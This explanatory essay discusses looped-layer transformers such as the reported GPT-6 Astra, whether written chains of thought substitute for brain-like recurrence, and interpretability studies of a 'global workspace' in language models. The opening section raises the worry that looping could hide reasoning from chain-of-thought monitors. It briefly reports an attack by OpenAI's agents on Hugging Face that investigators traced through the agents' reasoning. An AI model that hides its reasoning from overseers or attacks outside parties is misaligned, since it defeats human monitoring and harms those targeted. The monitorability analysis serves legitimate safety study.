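In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping layers, in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the few lines the industry recognises. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened.

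Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Once one company loops its layers, others may loop them more, until most of the reasoning is hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, said that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

Jakub Pachocki replied to this alarm by stating that the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chains of thought may become harder to monitor, but gave reasons unrelated to the architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

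If Pachocki's figure is right, the loops themselves matter little. Experiments on loops support this view, because a repeated layer has done no better than a separate one at equal depth. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Whether Astra ran 100 layers twice or had 200 separate ones, the longest chain of computation it could do without writing anything down would be 200 layers. Few people would have raised an alarm over 200 separate layers. By contrast, a model that repeated the same 100 layers 32 times would reach 3,200, and one that fed its state back over 10,000 tokens would reach a million.

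Looping also leaves the chain of thought in place, since a looped model still outputs a token after its last pass. Kahn writes that such a model's only output in natural language is the final answer, which is wrong for Geiping and colleagues' model and need not be true of any other. He also writes that studies have found looped transformers matching standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The comparisons at equal computation found savings of at most 18 percent, and often a loss. Savings as large as Kahn's are more plausible for parameters, since Marchenko and colleagues' looped model nearly matched a 72-layer model on maths with only 37 percent as many parameters.

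The critics' concern about precedent still holds after these corrections. A company could raise the number of loops from two to 20 without changing how the output looks, so outsiders would have to rely on what the company disclosed. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI says the model's written reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly where it is shorter and less informative. Looping could be the cause, but a more capable model might also write less because it makes fewer mistakes.

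OpenAI has not published how many layers Astra has, which of them it repeats or how many times, and it has never published the depth of GPT-4. It is also unclear how Pachocki counts depth. If he counts the layers behind each token, his statement rules out a long loop within a token but not feedback from one token to the next, because such feedback doesn't change that count. If he counts the longest chain between readable tokens, his statement rules out both. The press reports mention only looping, and Astra could succeed with multi-hop questions without feedback between tokens. Pachocki has promised more details of the design.

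## Is a written chain of thought equivalent to the brain's recurrence?

Astra, like nearly all language models, does its longest reasoning in text, however many loops it runs before each token. If that text does the same job as the brain's loops, the lack of loops in a forward pass matters much less. With enough tokens, a written chain of thought lets a transformer perform as many dependent steps as a problem needs. But it carries information differently from a brain, and it seems to replace deliberate thought much better than it replaces the updating that people do without noticing.

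### A model and its text form a loop

If the text counts as part of its state, a language model that reads its own writing is a recurrent system. Each new text is the old text followed by the token that the model chose after reading it:

text_t = text_{t−1} + model(text_{t−1}).

The same function works on its own result for as many steps as the model keeps writing.

Whether this loop is useful depends on what the model writes. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, explain this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Someone who has noted the last two numbers, 610 and 987, can add them to get the next, 1,597, but someone who has noted only that both are below 1,000 must start again from the beginning. A model that outputs only its chess moves has a similar problem, because the moves alone don't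 show where the pieces now stand. A chain of thought can describe the whole board. The model then turns its internal state into tokens, and later passes turn the tokens back into an internal state, so the text carries the state from one step to the next, as the loop does in a recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten simple tasks and compared it with small networks trained separately for each one. Writing out its steps raised GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a list has an odd number of 1s from 48 to 92 percent. On the seven tasks that need more memory, such as reversing a list, it scored zero without written steps, but with them it scored 56 percent on multiplication and at least 88 percent on the other six. A simple recurrent network scored perfectly on the three tasks that need little memory but only 28 to 62 percent on the other seven. A written chain of thought can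 therefore do more than simple recurrence, because the text also serves as memory that the model can reread.

GPT-4's zero scores are weaker evidence about depth than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They attribute the failures to the transformer's fixed number of layers, but sorting and multiplication are both in TC0, and a small transformer trained only to sort scored 92 percent. GPT-4 may instead have failed because it hadn't learned to do these tasks in one pass.

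The equivalence also holds only if the tokens can describe the state. A protein model whose only tokens are the 20 amino acids can't write down its intermediate results, and neither can a chess model whose only tokens are moves. Ordinary language can describe a chessboard, a data structure or a half-finished proof, so the argument works for language models but not for every transformer.

Human deliberation also seems to pass through a narrow channel. People chain operations slowly, apparently one result at a time, and their deliberate choices convey only about ten bits per second. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) suggests a further parallel, that the contents of the brain's global workspace behave like symbols, which are either present or absent. If so, people and language models both compress a rich internal state into something close to a symbol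 before the next deliberate step.

### What people don't need to say to themselves

Mozer and colleagues accept that writing out its reasoning lets a transformer compute more, but object that much of the brain's recurrent processing is not deliberate. A person reading about a fishing trip settles on a meaning for "bank" without noticing and then sticks to it. A person reading a novel doesn't keep repeating how two of the characters are related. Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences of this kind, though they think it suits calculus problems, which people also talk themselves through.

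Writing everything down would be expensive. Suppose that a reader had to keep track of 20 facts about a story and rewrote all of them after each of its 5,000 sentences. At ten tokens per fact, the notes would come to

20 × 10 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 tokens,

which is several times the length of the novel. Transformers can usually avoid this by looking back. If chapter two says that Anna is Peter's sister, attention can find the sentence when it matters. This works less well when no sentence states the current situation and the model has to work it out from a series of changes.

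A model must also use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues tried their guessing game with a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in text before answering. The model wrote that it had chosen 42 and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but it answered "lower" again when the user guessed 42. A written note affects the answer only if attention retrieves it, whereas a recurrent network's state is an input to every step. One failed game doesn't show how often this happens, and people also overlook their own notes.

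Mozer and colleagues support their view with examples and earlier studies, but they do not compare recurrent models with models that write out their reasoning. Their argument is most persuasive for language comprehension, where people revise many small beliefs at once. It is weaker for search, much of which people do deliberately, often with pen and paper. But search can also rely on fast updates to a large state, as in the recurrent Sokoban agent.

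### Comparing the two step by step

The table compares the features that matter most for long computations. Its entries for the brain are less certain than those for the model, because the model's designers know its mechanism exactly.

| Feature | Recurrence in the brain | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next step | The activity of many neurons, though deliberate thought seems to pass on very little at a time | One token to the bottom layer, plus cached results that only higher layers can read |
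| What happens to old states | New activity mostly overwrites them, and working memory holds about three or four items | The text and the cache keep them for as long as they fit in the model's context |
| When the process stops | Activity never stops, but a line of thought ends with a decision, a distraction or a loss of interest | When the model writes a token that ends its reasoning, or reaches a length limit |
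| How the steps are learned | Connections change with experience, including experience of the current task | Training on human text and then on rewards for correct answers, after which the weights usually stay fixed |
| Medium | Patterns of neural activity, mostly without words | Words, mathematical symbols and computer code |

The model has an advantage in memory. When a search reaches a dead end and has to return to an earlier choice, a transformer can look up exactly what it wrote, while a person without notes has to remember it or work it out again. The difference may be less sharp, because some neuroscientists think the brain also stores recent items in temporary synaptic changes, which a suitable cue can reactivate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention this possibility but think transformers use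 such storage much more heavily and reliably.

The brain has the advantage when a thought isn't ready to put into words, because it can keep the thought active and develop it over many cycles. A standard transformer can develop an unwritten idea only until it runs out of layers, though designs that feed an internal vector back into the model remove this limit.

Differences in learning may matter as much. A model learns to write out steps largely from text that people wrote for readers. Reinforcement learning can then reward any reasoning that leads to correct answers, including kinds that people rarely write down. The resulting steps may work well for the model without resembling those a person would take.

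### Are the same problems costly for both?

Both people and reasoning models can spend longer on harder problems, so researchers can check whether the same problems are hard for both. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave seven kinds of reasoning problem to people and to models trained to reason in text. They measured how long people took to respond and how many tokens the models wrote before answering. Tokens are a better measure than seconds for a model, because its speed depends on the hardware. Among problems of the same kind, people's response times correlated with the models' token counts, and the kinds that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens.

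Later work suggests that the match extends to problems without an obvious number of steps. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that involve explaining some evidence and whose form doesn't reveal their difficulty. Effort matched here too, and people and models tended to make similar errors. The match improved in all three models tested when they could explore several lines of reasoning. People may also have been considering alternatives, but a better match in total effort can't show that they were.

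Two systems can use completely different methods even when the amounts of work they do are highly correlated. For example, insertion sort and merge sort both need more comparisons as a list gets longer. Insertion sort puts each item into its place among the items already sorted, which takes about n²/4 comparisons on average for a list of n items. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half and merges the sorted parts, which takes about n × log₂ n.

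| Length of list | Comparisons by insertion | Comparisons by merging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 32 | 256 | 160 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.99 because both methods require more work for longer lists. Similarly, a puzzle with more conditions may take people more time and models more tokens, even if people and models handle the conditions differently.

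Token counts are also a rough measure of a model's work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and found that changing how much reasoning they could do did not change how closely their effort matched people's. The paper suggests that the number of layers each token needs might be a better measure of effort, since a hard calculation and a routine phrase can take the same number of tokens.

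Critics of de Varda and colleagues have asked whether the reasoning text is partly a performance. De Varda and colleagues reply that the text's length can predict human effort even if the text doesn't faithfully record what the model computed. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but in making it they also concede that length is weak evidence about the computation behind the text. A stronger test of likeness would check whether, within single problems, people slow down at the same steps where the model writes more, and whether the same hint removes the delay for both.

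### Reasoning without the language network

A chain of thought is made of words, like the inner voice that many people hear when they reason, but the brain does much of its reasoning without language. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). Some people with damage to the brain's language areas are almost unable to produce or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when they read or listen to sentences, but hardly at all when they do sums or solve many kinds of non-verbal problem.

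These findings count against treating a chain of thought as a transcript of human reasoning. The loops that support a person's reasoning mostly run outside the language network, and the words people write are a selective report of the results. A model trained on such reports has to fill the gaps in them with its own computation, which need not resemble the writer's.

The findings are less of a problem for the claim that text can support the same computations. Zhang and colleagues' argument requires a code that can represent intermediate results, whether or not brains use the same code. The evidence also doesn't rule out symbols in human thought. Dehaene and Naccache suppose that people have a "language of thought", a symbolic code with its own grammar, which could survive the loss of ordinary language. Moreover, the patients had used language for decades before their injuries, so their cases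 show that adults can reason without it, but not that they could have learned to reason in the same way without it.

### A workspace in a network without loops

Language models don't put all their reasoning into text either. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that part of what goes on inside its Claude models resembles the global workspace of the brain. They looked for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

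J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the internal vector at that layer and h_final is the vector from which the model chooses a token, at the same position or a later one. This measures how a small change at layer ℓ tends to affect what the model says, averaged over a thousand texts. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the internal vectors. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors.

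The active directions often represent unwritten steps in a calculation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements changed the answer as predicted in 70 percent of 50 two-step questions. In another experiment, they made the same replacement, such as "China" for "France", in sentences about a country's capital, language and continent. Across four categories of concept, the answer changed to fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the replacement was twice as strong. In the successful trials, different parts of the network were evidently using the same representation, much as the theory predicts for a workspace.

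Some processing does not depend on these directions. After a passage in Spanish, replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the model's answers about the passage. It identified the language as French and named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the division between deliberate thought and automatic skill in people.

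Writing out its steps reduced the model's dependence on the workspace. Researchers removed the most active directions across a band of layers and gave the model school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers infer that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its workspace. This is some of the best evidence that written steps serve the same function as an internal state, though it concerns the model's internal state and not a brain's.

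The resemblance to the brain is functional. According to the theory, loops between distant brain areas keep an item active and send it to many other areas, whereas in Claude the broadcast travels up through the layers of a single pass. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively higher layers.

Dehaene and Naccache, who exchanged ideas with the researchers during the work, list among the key differences between transformers and brains that transformers have almost no self-sustaining activity. A transformer does nothing until it receives input, whereas a brain remains active at rest. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers and the stream of written tokens may each partly compensate for this. The parallels also impress them, but they helped create the theory that the results appear to support, so their enthusiasm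 should be discounted somewhat.

Part of the likeness also comes from the method, which searches for directions linked to single tokens. It will therefore find contents that look like words and miss ideas that have no one-token name, so the finding can't show whether a model's unwritten thought is mostly verbal. The finding also concerns only which information a model can use and report, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

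### Does a loop make the workspace more like the brain's?

If the human workspace depends on loops, we might expect a model with loops to have a more human one. In September, Wang and Reid (2026) used the same method to test two looped models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*: Ouro, which has four loops, and Geiping and colleagues' Huginn, which ran 16 loops in these tests. They compared these with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 separate layers.

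Both looped models had a workspace of the kind Gurnee and colleagues described, but neither sustained its contents as the brain is thought to. Ouro rebuilds them in every loop. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38 percent of trials when they repeated the replacement in loops two, three and four, but in only 21 percent when they made it in loop two alone. In many of the failures, the new answer became more likely at first, but later loops recomputed the old one from the original text.

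Huginn keeps working out its answer afresh from the input and has a memory of only about two loops, so it is less like a brain holding a thought in mind than it first seemed. For some questions, the unspoken answer became readable by the second or third loop and remained so through all 16. But Huginn also receives the original input again at every loop. When Wang and Reid cut off that input from the eighth loop on, the answer became unreadable within about two loops. When they instead switched the input to a different question, the model answered the new question in all 30 tests, even if the switch came as late as the twelfth loop.

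Loops also did not make the models handle ambiguous input in a more brain-like way. Global workspace theory predicts that such an input will suddenly settle into one interpretation as it enters the workspace. Wang and Reid blended two concepts in varying proportions and found a sharp switch from one to the other in the ordinary transformer, a more gradual one in Ouro and none that they could detect in Huginn. Training may explain these differences between the models, because a version of Ouro given further training in reasoning switched more sharply.

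Wang and Reid tested only one model of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of size and training. Their method also misses any information that a model holds but doesn't use for the next token, so it could overlook a more lasting store. The results show that a network can have a workspace with or without loops, and that running the same layers repeatedly does not by itself make a network retain a thought. A model that passed its internal state from one token to the next would resemble the brain more closely, but Wang and Reid did not test one.
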